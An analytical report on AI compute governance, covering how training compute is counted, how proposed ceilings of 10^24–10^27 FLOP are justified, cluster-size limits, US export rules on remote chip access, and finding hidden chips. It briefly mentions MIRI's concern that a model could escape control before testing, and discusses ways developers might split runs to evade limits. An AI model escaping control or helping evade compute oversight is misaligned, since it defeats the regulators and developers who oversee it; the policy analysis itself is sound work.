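Before a large run, developers usually train smaller models to test methods and settings. The Commission exempts this compute if it improves the final model only through what people learn from the experiments. Aguirre exempts trial models that people discard on their own judgement. SB 53 does not mention trials. MIRI counts large automated searches over training settings if they update parameters. Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches of a project, because developers could otherwise hide a substantial part of their work.

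Aguirre's and the Commission's exemptions both depend on a person making the choice. If a program trains a thousand variants and keeps the best one, the discarded variants influence the result without anyone learning from them, so their compute should arguably count under either rule. As developers automate more of their research, it will become harder to tell which experiments are exempt.

### One invented model, two totals

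Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP. A developer trains a teacher model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 4 trillion tokens, and an automatic filter keeps half. The developer then trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on the remaining 2 trillion. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the student generates 5 trillion tokens and trains on 1 trillion of them.

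| Stage | Calculation | Commission's rule (FLOP) | Aguirre's rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 150 billion × 10 trillion | not counted | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing the student's data | 2 × 150 billion × 4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Training the student | 6 × 20 billion × 2 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing | 2 × 20 billion × 5 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
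| Reinforcement learning: learning | 6 × 20 billion × 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| **Total** | | **1.8 × 10^24** | **1.08 × 10^25** |

The student model uses less than a fifth of its allowance under the Commission's rule but is illegal under Aguirre's rule. An inspector who counted only the reinforcement learning would find 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the total under Aguirre's rule.

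Aguirre's rule would also allow the teacher, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but ban the student, even though the student may well be less capable. A supporter could reply that this is necessary to stop developers from passing capabilities along a chain of models that are each under the ceiling. But the rule would also ban some small models that add little danger beyond that of their legal teachers.

### Weights already released

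According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many are public, and no government could recall every copy. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that included the original training compute would make even brief fine-tuning of these models illegal. If the ceiling counted only new compute, a developer could add up to another 10^24 FLOP to a model that was already over it.

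MIRI proposes a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, a compromise that allows modest changes to the released models but not large ones. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's sets a fixed numerical limit for post-training.

For DeepSeek-V3, this limit would allow further training on about 450 billion tokens, 3% of the original amount. It would probably have blocked R1, if the rough subtraction above is about right. Because the limit is fixed, it is much looser for small models. A model with a billion parameters could train on 17 trillion more tokens, more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The Commission's one-third rule adjusts for size, but a third of V3's compute is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than MIRI would allow for a new model.

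According to the notes to MIRI's draft, the limit is meant for models that predate the agreement. But the draft defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, so the limit would apply to new models too. On that reading, the hypothetical student model's reinforcement learning would break the limit, even though all of the student's own training totals only 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer might try to avoid this by moving the reinforcement learning into pre-training, which the draft defines broadly enough to include some reinforcement learning.

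The limit also applies to each run separately, and the draft has no clear rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. Inspectors would notice a series of runs just under 10^23 FLOP, but not a series below 10^22, where runs need no approval. A cumulative limit for each set of weights would cover both series, but a regulator would still have to find the small runs.

### Reporting and checking the count

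Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, with specific exclusions. New training methods would then count from the start, and developers would have to argue for an exemption. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report of the purpose, calculation and total for each activity, with reasons for any exemption or estimate. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a threshold doesn't discourage safety testing. But the developer would have to show that the work did not also make the model more capable.

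The proposal also includes a separate threshold for cost. A developer can keep its compute low by paying people to write training data, or keep its costs low by having a model write it. If the developer buys a teacher model's outputs from another company, it may not know how much compute went into them, but an auditor can check how much it paid.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25. That error is tolerable for a reporting threshold, but under a ban at 10^25 it would make an illegal model appear legal. A ban could instead require the top of the estimated range to stay below the ceiling.

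Regulators also have few ways to check what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on companies' own figures. None has an independent technical way to detect an undisclosed run, or to confirm that a developer has not used distillation or fine-tuning to avoid a threshold.

Cloud companies' usage records could provide a partial check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that the total compute a customer uses is an upper limit on the size of any single run. If that total is below the ceiling, the customer cannot have trained an illegal model from scratch on those machines. But the records wouldn't show what the customer did elsewhere, or how much compute another company had already put into the weights or training data the customer used.

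## How the training ceiling is chosen

Nobody knows how much training compute a model needs to gain a dangerous capability, such as designing a pathogen or doing AI research without people. Anyone who proposes a ceiling has to start from an amount they can estimate, called an anchor, and then allow a margin for what they don't know. The anchor may be the compute used to train an existing model, an estimate based on the human brain, or the size of the smallest training project that inspectors could find.

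Legislators also had to choose a number for reporting thresholds, and they said little about how they chose it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointed out that none of the policies using 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP justified the number over a smaller or larger one. A ceiling needs a better justification than a reporting threshold, because a badly chosen ceiling bans useful models or permits a dangerous one, rather than producing too much or too little paperwork.

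### Anchors and the numbers they give

Most proposals set the ceiling relative to the frontier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts a threshold above the frontier at 10^26 FLOP, one at the frontier at 10^25 and one below it at 10^24. Models above the frontier may have new, unpredictable capabilities, and those at the frontier may already be dangerous. The lowest threshold is the most cautious but may burden developers of harmless models. These figures were already out of date when they were published in March 2025, because xAI had released Grok 3 a month earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

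The simplest rule is to cap training compute at the largest run so far, which is Grok 4's at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This would still allow more capable models, because the largest run no longer produces the best one. If Anthropic has mostly stayed within 10^26 FLOP, as reported, it could use about five times as much compute on its next model, along with better methods. A ceiling meant to freeze capability would therefore have to be lower.

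MIRI notes that a freeze on AI capabilities would suit people who worry about jobs, since even small improvements could put more people out of work. MIRI itself aims to prevent superintelligence, which a ceiling above the frontier could in principle still do. But it can't tell how far above would be safe, so it recommends a ceiling below the frontier.

Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. They cite arms control treaties as evidence that states have previously accepted limits below their current level. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads. They say such precedents show that a measure is politically feasible, but not that it will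 work.

Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP as a starting point for the ceiling because it exceeded the compute of every model trained by March 2025, and he would raise or lower it as people learn how capability scales. It was about three times the compute used for Grok 3, a gap that would close in about eight months at the fivefold annual growth seen since 2020. He calls a compute limit a blunt tool because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He doubts that a limit would prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it were quite low. He relies on licensing and strict legal liability to prevent that, and on the ceiling to prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

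The human brain provides a reference point that doesn't depend on what companies have built. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP. Spread over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, this is 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of one H100. If developers found a training method as efficient as the brain, a run of 10^24 FLOP might produce a system with human abilities. MIRI's ceiling is the same figure, but this seems to be a coincidence, since MIRI argues from existing models.

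The brain is a weak anchor for two reasons. First, nobody can count a brain's floating-point operations, so its speed has to be estimated, and a tenfold error in the estimate moves the anchor tenfold. Second, learning can be more efficient than it is in people. Forethought points out that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that their study material could be much better, and that evolution had to work within biological constraints. It cites an estimate that these factors leave room for a further improvement of four to ten orders of magnitude. Taken literally, that estimate means human-level training could need only 10^14 to 10^20 FLOP. No law could enforce a ceiling that low, because one H100 at its peak can perform 10^20 FLOP in 28 hours.

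A commenter on MIRI's post argued that if superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, the plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low, and what governments can enforce should be central to the choice of ceiling. By that reasoning, the choice also depends on how small a cluster governments can detect. At 40% utilisation, a year-long run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 80 H100s, one of 10^25 takes about 800, and one of 10^27 takes about 80,000. An authority that could reliably find only clusters of 1,000 chips or more could not be sure of stopping the 10^25 run. MIRI accepts that a higher ceiling would be easier to monitor but gives this little weight.

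### MIRI's reasoning for 10^24 and 10^22

MIRI prefers a limit based on compute because a developer can test a model only after training it, which may be too late. Al Ramiah and colleagues also prefer compute as the trigger for a pause, adding that evaluations can't cover every risk an advanced system might pose.

Developers use scaling laws, which Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020, to forecast the results of large training runs from small ones. These laws relate pre-training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Roughly, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage. But no one can tell from the loss alone whether a model can design a weapon or automate research. To derive a ceiling from the loss, someone would have to know the loss at which such an ability appears.

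MIRI mentions two ways to predict a model's abilities from its loss or training compute. One looks for the loss at which the model's text becomes indistinguishable from a person's. The other links loss or compute to benchmark scores, which helps only if the benchmark resembles the real task. Both rely on scaling laws, which assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and at present methods change faster than anyone can fit the curve. Forecasts might become fairly reliable if a halt on research succeeded.

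The ceiling also allows for delay, because MIRI expected the agreement to take effect a year or two after it wrote the proposal. At the threefold annual improvement in training efficiency that MIRI cites as a slow estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the original methods. That range includes DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Part of the apparent margin below the frontier is therefore only an allowance for the time before the agreement takes effect. The draft dates from November 2025, so almost a year of that time has already passed.

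MIRI also thinks frontier models may be close to being dangerous. When it wrote, companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Evaluations might also miss some of a model's abilities. MIRI judged that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but negotiators would have to make that judgement again for each new generation.

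MIRI concludes from this uncertainty that the ceiling should be low. It compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake. The comparison works if the cliff exists and braking does little harm compared with going over the edge. Readers who doubt that more compute leads to a catastrophe will not accept the first condition, and MIRI does not try to persuade them in its argument about thresholds.

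Monitoring starts at the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. This threshold is about a thirtieth of GPT-3's training compute, and models of that size have so far appeared harmless. By monitoring training runs between the two thresholds, the authority could also see whether methods were still improving despite the ban on research.

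MIRI describes the two thresholds, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, as gambles. The first gamble is that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement. The second is that 10^22 FLOP is not enough even with an illegally developed algorithm. Such an algorithm would be useful mainly in runs below 10^22 FLOP, because inspectors would check the methods of any larger run. Both gambles could fail if someone used a hidden cluster, because nobody would check its methods or the total compute used.

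DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are open-weight models, which anyone can download. A ceiling of 10^24 would forbid training them today but would not remove any danger they already pose. Users would also lose less than if they had only models trained under the ceiling, since the models they kept would be stronger than most that newcomers could legally train from scratch.

### How well training compute predicts capability

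All of these anchors except the one based on detection assume that compute says something about capability. The largest recent test is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They then fitted this relationship:

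log-odds of the score = constant + b × log(compute) + period + company + remainder

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The period term captures methods that spread across the whole industry, the company term captures lasting differences between developers, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. With period and company held constant, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. This multiplies the odds by 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would score about 69%.

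Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the differences in scores. The share rises to about 45% among models from ten major developers. Within a single company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, it would need 186 times as much.

At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attributed 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These were the top-scoring models of the first and last periods. Below the frontier, methods mattered more. Among major developers, the smallest amount of compute used to reach a fixed, low score fell from about 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a factor of 50. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

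The frontier result is less certain than its percentages suggest. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, and the paper's figure for the rise in the top models' compute, a factor of nearly 5,000, is hard to reconcile with other figures. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. Epoch AI's higher estimate for GPT-4.5 is only 250 times that. If compute rose by less than the paper's figure, methods would account for more of the improvement.

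The data also end in March 2025, and the compute formula leaves out reinforcement learning. The reported compute of Anthropic's 2026 models, well below Grok 4's, suggests compute and capability have since become less closely linked at the frontier. Training compute still seems a useful guide to the best the field can do at a given time, but a poor guide to what any one model can do.

A ceiling has to hold against the best model that anyone can train beneath it, not the typical one. Suppose the aim is that no new model should exceed today's best for two years, and that today's best used 10^26 FLOP. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the ceiling must be nine times lower, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency also varies between models, about equally in both directions, a model at the 90th percentile might perform as well as a typical one trained with six times the compute.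 Dividing by six gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI doesn't present its number this way, but the calculation shows that two reasonable allowances can lower the ceiling by nearly two orders of magnitude. If today's best model is itself unusually efficient, as seems likely, the second allowance lowers the ceiling more than necessary.

A cap on training compute also misses gains from inference, since a model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as a better, though still imperfect, measure of capability. If the weights were equal, a thousandfold increase in inference compute would make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute, which is the difference between Aguirre's ceiling and MIRI's.

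The exchange is probably less favourable in practice. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a model below a training threshold might become as powerful as models above it by using more inference compute. But he notes that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Getting past such plateaus takes substantial research. Adding inference to the threshold would be awkward, because the same model would be legal or illegal depending on how someone used it. Aguirre's separate limit on running speed addresses part of this problem.

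### Objections and replies

MIRI concedes the first objection, that a ceiling far below the frontier would give up large benefits. It says it wants the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase catastrophic risk, and that too low a ceiling would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". It replies that people would keep existing models and that developers could get exemptions for purposes such as medicine. This reply is stronger for the first year or two of a halt than for later years, because the loss would keep growing over decades and the exemptions would not cover a better general-purpose assistant.

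Another commenter on MIRI's post objected that existing law doesn't treat 10^24 FLOP as the frontier. The EU threshold is ten times as high, and California's is a hundred times as high. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, partly because it affects only a few companies once or twice a year. Politicians may therefore regard MIRI's number as extreme. The commenter also suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety, and MIRI agreed that it was trying to supply the safety analysis.

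The comparison with existing law shows how far politicians would have to move, but it gives little evidence of where danger begins. Regulators choose a reporting threshold partly to keep the number of cases manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, which could strain the authorities reviewing them. Under a ban, nobody may train models above the ceiling, so regulators have none to review. They instead have to catch violators and approve runs below the ceiling.

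Hooker doubts that compute measures risk at all. In 2024, she pointed out that Llama 3 8B easily outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She attributed much of the progress to better data and training techniques. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, do increase with scale, but they already occur far below 10^25 FLOP. She concluded that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

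Her examples are weaker evidence against a ceiling than they seem. They compare models by parameter count, but a small model trained on far more text can use a similar amount of compute to a large one. They also compare new small models with older large ones, which shows that methods improve. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by Transformer, an online publication about AI, made the main counterargument in the GPT-4 era. It granted that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones but noted that the frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. The figures from Mertens and colleagues support both sides, because compute is the dominant factor at the frontier but a weak one across the field as a whole.

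Hooker proposed replacing fixed thresholds with a percentile of the models released each year, and using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. A percentile could work for choosing which models to inspect. A ban based on a percentile would get stricter each year, because removing the top tenth of models one year would lower the cut-off for the next.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defended compute thresholds against Hooker. They considered compute the best available first filter because it is easy to measure, is known before training, and makes a threshold hard to evade without losing capability. They argued that regulators should then evaluate the models it catches and decide what measures each one needs. This closer look makes it less serious if the threshold is low enough to catch harmless models or high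 enough to miss dangerous ones. Compute alone should generally not determine the final measures, as it does in most cap proposals.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that compute thresholds should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone, partly because it doesn't measure how widely people use a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) assigns each system to the highest risk tier that any of its measures indicates. Compute therefore sets "a floor, not a ceiling" on the tier, and a model from a small training run can still be placed in a high one.

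These are good reasons not to treat a model as safe because it is below the ceiling, but they are weaker reasons against having a ceiling, because testing a finished model comes too late if training itself creates the danger. If the concern is that a model might help a criminal, evaluators can test it after training and keep it from the public. MIRI fears that a model could escape control or be stolen before anyone finishes testing it. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a developer can safely hold a dangerous model it hasn't released. Heim and Koessler's position is partly compatible with MIRI's, since they would allow precautionary measures based on compute if regulators could remove them once they proved unnecessary.

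### Too high or too low

If the ceiling is too high, someone may legally train a model that causes a catastrophe. If it's too low, people go without useful models for no gain in safety. Suppose each tenfold increase in the ceiling brings benefits worth B, and adds a probability p of a catastrophe that costs H. Raising the ceiling is worthwhile if:

B > p × H

Someone who expects the worst outcome to be a serious but recoverable disaster might put H at 20 times B. With p at 1%, the expected harm of a step is then a fifth of the benefit, so the ceiling should go up. Someone who fears extinction might put H at 10,000 times B, which makes the expected harm a hundred times the benefit at the same p. If p stays at 1% for each step, the first person would raise the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP and could go further, while the second would keep it at 10^24.

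This explains how people who weigh the errors differently end up with ceilings a thousandfold apart. The uncertainty spans many orders of magnitude, and the calculation gives no reason to choose a ceiling in the middle of that range unless p changes within it. It might change at the frontier, because developers have trained models up to that level without a catastrophe. That record makes the frontier an attractive anchor, but it covers only the methods used so far. Other safeguards also change p. Aguirre fears extinction too, but he can accept a higher ceiling than MIRI because he expects licensing and liability to stop many dangerous projects below it.

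A ceiling set too low is easier to correct than one set too high, because governments can raise it later but can't recall a model whose weights have spread. This favours starting low, though a low ceiling can also do lasting harm. If it delays a medical discovery, people who would have benefited may die before it arrives.

A lower ceiling can also be broken sooner if large clusters remain. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep operating, and they acknowledge that a country that abandoned their proposed agreement might therefore need little time to attempt to build a superintelligence. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take nine and a half months to reach 10^27 FLOP. It would pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, so inspectors would have to be monitoring the cluster before the run began.

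## Limits on the size of a cluster

A training ceiling limits the total number of operations in a run. That count is in the developer's logs, and nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether its chips have done 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP. Chips and electricity are much easier to observe, since thousands of chips in one place need a large power connection and a cooling plant. For this reason, MIRI's draft agreement and *A Narrow Path* both limit cluster size as well as training compute.

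A cluster limit also determines how quickly anyone who obeys it could complete a forbidden run:

shortest forbidden run = training ceiling ÷ fastest permitted speed

Dividing the cap on training compute, in FLOP, by the cap on cluster size, in FLOP/s, gives the minimum number of seconds the largest legal cluster would need to reach the training cap. A million seconds is less than twelve days, and a hundred million is just over three years. Legislators can therefore choose the two caps together so that inspectors have enough time to notice a training run before it exceeds the limit.

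### How long a forbidden run would take

Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Larger clusters would stay legal inside monitored facilities, where inspectors could check that the chips were doing permitted work, such as running existing models.

At MIRI's assumed 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, 16 H100s take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. That gives inspectors plenty of time to catch someone training a new model above the ceiling. They have much less time to enforce the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in ten weeks, or six months at 40% utilisation. The owner could download a strong open-weight model and train it past that limit in a building that inspectors have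 no reason to visit.

Under *A Narrow Path*, the largest legal facility would run at 10^19 FLOP/s. At full speed, it would take 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years, to reach the ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, and at 40% utilisation it would take nearly eight years. The plan's licensing thresholds, 10^17 FLOP/s and 10^25 FLOP, have the same ratio, so they give the same times.

At 40% utilisation, a facility of 10^19 FLOP/s performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, an eighth of what *A Narrow Path* allows. Few developers would start a run that takes eight years, because better methods would make it obsolete long before it finished. The cluster limit may therefore matter more than the ceiling. To use the full allowance sooner, a developer would have to combine several facilities.

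Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to inference, so it doesn't directly limit training clusters. A limit on a whole facility restricts both training and inference, since the same chips can do either. If a law applied Aguirre's figure to training clusters, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 116 days.

### Chips, FLOP/s, processing performance and megawatts

Inspectors can check a limit on the number of chips by counting them, but some chips are much faster than others. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the rated performance of the earlier H100. A law that allowed 16 chips of any kind would permit more computing power as chips improved, which is why MIRI counts in H100-equivalents.

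A limit in FLOP/s adjusts for faster chips but has to specify a number format. A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s could mean 10,000 H100s if the law counted 16-bit operations, or 5,000 if it counted 8-bit operations.

US export rules avoid this problem with a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that TPP comes from the manufacturer's performance claims, and that regulators add up the figures for all the chips in a group. The total therefore doesn't measure utilisation or the speed of the connections between chips.

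The export rules have used TPP to set limits of very different sizes. A January 2025 rule from the Biden administration let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. It also gave most countries a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

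Megawatts are the easiest unit to check from outside, because the utility already meters them, but power is only a rough guide to computation. Meta's cluster of 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts (MW), or 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. At that rate, a 20 MW site, the size used in a proposed US moratorium on data centres, could run about 12,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of one kilowatt per chip, which would give 20,000.

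At 40% utilisation, 12,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in 24 days, and 20,000 reach it in two weeks. Either cluster would pass MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days. A 20 MW limit on each site would therefore do little to enforce a ceiling at either level, although a run of 10^27 FLOP would still take four to seven years. The limit also weakens as chips become more efficient. If a new generation does twice as much arithmetic per watt, a prohibited run takes half as long at the same power.

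### Export rules that limit computing capacity

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Companies based in China couldn't legally buy the best chips, but they seemed free to rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips, partly because data centres there could sell computing power to Chinese customers.

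In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued an interim final rule to close this route. In its announcement, which refers to AI chips as "super intelligence" chips, BIS (2026) said that companies should not be able to get round the limits on shipping chips by using the chips remotely. The rule took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

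The rule applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP of computing capacity to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent company is based in one of these places. Anyone who knowingly exports advanced chips to such a data centre anywhere outside the United States needs a licence. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed the threshold. It would take five of Nvidia's racks of 72 B200s to exceed it.

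An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between several buildings. The rule applies the threshold to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which include "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Four sites with 200 H100s each would together exceed the threshold if they were linked in this way and served Chinese customers.

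Much of the enforcement falls on the chip seller, who must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't give enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the forbidden use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country who trains models for a Chinese company. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, if the parties submit a report.

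Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case.

This is narrower than a cluster limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without triggering the new threshold, and rent the rest to anyone outside the listed countries. The rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported.

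BIS also has a second test, which has no minimum size. It now says a 2023 rule already required a licence if a company from a listed country used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. This would cover a site with 700 H100s that served only one Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable, and many companies had understood the 2023 rule differently.

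The 12 million TPP threshold still allows serious training. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size, about 750 H100s, could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months. It would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than a century to reach 10^27.

An earlier draft would have regulated the connections between chips more directly. In March 2026, Reuters saw a Commerce Department document that proposed licences for chip exports almost everywhere, with stricter conditions for larger installations. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence. According to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, an exemption would have required the exporter to monitor the chips and the recipient to use software that stopped anyone from linking the chips to others to form a cluster.

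The software condition is meant to stop owners from getting round an exemption for small installations by linking several together. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s take 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but ten such installations working together take three. Software would be a weak barrier if the owner could replace it, so the exporter's monitoring would have had to detect tampering. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft within days of the Reuters story, without giving details.

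The next table converts these limits into numbers of H100s and shows how long a cluster at each limit would take to complete three training runs at 40% utilisation. The conversions use the H100's peak 16-bit throughput.

| Limit | H100s | TPP (millions) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, outside monitored facilities | 16 | 0.25 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
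| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 100 | 1.6 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | 758 | 12 | 38 days | 1 year | 105 years |
| Draft of March 2026, exemption | 1,000 | 16 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 80 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10,000 | 160 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 20 MW site | 12,000–20,000 | 190–320 | 1.4–2.4 days | 14–24 days | 4–7 years |

The largest proposed cluster limit is about a thousand times the smallest, and the proposed ceilings on training compute vary by a similar factor. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP needs a cluster limit in the tens or low hundreds of chips to give inspectors months to act, while a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP can work with a limit of 10,000 chips.

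### Finding and monitoring the chips

A small limit gives inspectors more time but requires them to find much smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten examined whether the enforcement measures in their eight proposals would still work as the limit got smaller. They considered only whether the measures are technically possible, not whether governments or companies would accept them.

Monitoring is easiest in facilities the authority already knows about. Inspectors would have continuous access at first, supported by tamper-proof cameras and meters on the power supply and network. They could rerun parts of a declared job and compare the results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and in the worst case the authority could shut down the whole site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work at any cluster size, though the cost rises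 as more owners fall under the rules. They leave out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, which might also allow some forbidden training.

The authority would record new chips in a register like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, and track each chip to a monitored facility. This is feasible because production depends on a few companies. Besides TSMC, these include the three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories. Stealing enough chips in transit to exceed the limit would be easier under a low limit than a high one, but Koopmanschap and Barten find no size at which the register would stop working.

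Chips that owners have already hidden are much harder to deal with. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but had matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Its search for facilities covered only large, visible sites, so a government could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

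Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Most buildings that small have no cooling towers, so the equipment stands out. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. With 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container and needs only common air-conditioning units.

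The 10 MW figure is based mainly on one open-source project by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found all the sites above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish the size below which detection fails, and intelligence agencies may have much better methods.

Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike most offices and shops, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit. The estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100s.

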